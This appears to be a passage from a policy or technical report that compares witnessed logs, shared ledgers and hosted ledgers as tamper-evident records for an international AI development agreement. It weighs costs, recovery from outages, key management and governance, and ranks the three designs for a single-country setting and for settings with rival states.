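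Witnessed logs are the cheapest to run. In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, Valsorda puts the cost of a public log for web certificates at $10,000 a year, including hardware, hosting and bandwidth. It runs on one server, and one person working office hours can probably keep it available enough. Valsorda (2026) reported in *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* that the log was using two processor cores and 300 MB of memory in April 2026. Four such logs would cost $40,000 a year, and the AI logs would have far fewer entries.

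Older software can make a log far more expensive. Aas (2025) reported in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that cloud costs for Let's Encrypt's old logs were approaching seven figures a year, mainly because they kept their data in relational databases. The AI logs would be too small to have that problem. A bigger unknown is what seven reliable witnesses would charge. Google asks anyone who wants witnessing with a service guarantee to get in touch.

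#### Outages, keys and upgrades

A shared ledger recovers well from the failure of one machine, because a replacement can copy the missing blocks from other members. A witnessed log is harder to recover. Valsorda warns that backups are useless for a certificate log, since restoring one would undo entries that the operator had already promised to publish. Suppose developer A's server fails on Tuesday and A restores Monday's copy. Any new entries A adds will then conflict with the root that witnesses signed on Tuesday, and the accident will look like an attempt to rewrite the log. A could avoid this by recovering Tuesday's entries from the regulators' copies before adding anything.

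O can replace a key easily because it holds all seven, but one theft can expose them all. EBSI's operators each back up their own private keys, and an operator that loses its key can't get a copy from anyone else. In the shared AI ledger, five parties would have to approve a replacement key. If a witness changes its key, every reader has to get the new one from a source it trusts.

A shared ledger most easily turns into a hosted one during upgrades. All seven validators have to follow compatible rules, and seven separate technical teams may take months to agree on a change. EBSI's central service desk saves time by issuing new configurations, some of which are installed remotely and automatically on the operators' nodes. Doing the same for the AI log would make it depend on a single software supplier again.

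Witnesses can upgrade separately as long as they can still read and sign the same kind of root, but transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that an early witness network had trouble with software updates and with adding new logs to its list. The group's newer network has 15 special-purpose devices with custodians around the world. A single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, so the AI parties should count the whole network as one of their seven witnesses.

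The Sovrin ledger, which supported digital identity documents, shows how running costs can end shared control without an attack. Many organisations, called stewards, ran its nodes. In February 2025 the Sovrin Foundation (2025) announced a likely shutdown, citing falling use, the strain of upgrading nodes, stewards' low participation in governance and a $2 million debt from an earlier board. The foundation dissolved that May. According to the Sovrin Foundation (2026), the ledger remains as a read-only archive. Its caretaker, the company Trinsic, calls itself the "sole Steward", so anyone who relied on Sovrin for shared control now relies on one company. To avoid the same outcome, the AI parties would need a way to fund their validators for the full ten years.

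### One country with courts that everyone accepts

If all seven parties are in one country and accept its courts, exposing an abuse is nearly as good as preventing it. A judge can fine A for signing two histories, order O to reconnect Z, or order A to add X's finding to its log. The audits that Shamis and colleagues propose need such a court, but the court would only have to re-run the entries between two saved checkpoints, so it wouldn't need to operate the system.

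Witnessed logs are the best choice here. They cost the least, A's own signature is evidence against it, and a court can correct their main weakness, refused entries. The shared ledger prevents more abuses but costs more, and seven validators in one country give little protection against that country's government. The hosted ledger comes last because O may hold all the evidence a court would need. If a law made O send every party a signed root each week, O would be much easier to hold to account, but the hosted ledger would then work much like a witnessed log with seven unnecessary validators.

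### Two rival states with no common court

Suppose the parties are in two rival states that don't accept each other's courts. If A signs two conflicting histories, the other state can publish the proof, impose sanctions or leave the agreement, but nobody can order A's government to hand over records. The opponents are also much stronger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers states that spend billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on defeating verification.

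The hosted ledger is hardly acceptable in this setting, because whichever state controls O can rewrite the log or cut off its rival. The shared ledger gives each state a full copy before any dispute begins. It also prevents A from changing an old figure, which matters because no court will hear evidence of the change. It can also enforce rules that require both sides' approval.

But dividing the seven validators between two states doesn't work. One state would have at least four, while the ledger tolerates only two faulty validators. If they were split four to three, neither state could add a block alone, and either could stop the log. If they were split five to two, the state with five could write whatever it liked.

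Adding neutral members solves this in theory. If each state has two validators and three independent countries have one each, neither state can stop or split the log alone. But a state could still do so by corrupting just one neutral member, which might be cheap for a government with billions to spend. With ten validators, two for each state and six for neutral countries, the log would tolerate three faulty ones, so a state would have to corrupt two neutral members.

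Witnesses need the same balance, but readers can adapt more easily when it fails. If one state's witnesses stop signing, regulator Y can count different ones without a vote. Y would have to make sure that X still counted enough of the same witnesses, or compare roots with X directly, because otherwise A could show them different histories. Y would also have to download every entry promptly, because witnesses keep only roots and a government could order its developers to stop serving the entries behind them.

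| Setting | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country with accepted courts | Witnessed logs | Shared ledger | Hosted ledger |
| Two rival states and several neutral countries | Shared ledger | Witnessed logs | Hosted ledger |
| Two rival states alone | Witnessed logs | Shared ledger | Hosted ledger |

These rankings depend on the first five events. A state that couldn't alter the log could still order a developer to file a false figure or leave out a run, and would have no reason to prefer one design over another. Rival states would therefore need to agree on inspections before the choice between a shared ledger and witnessed logs made much difference to either.
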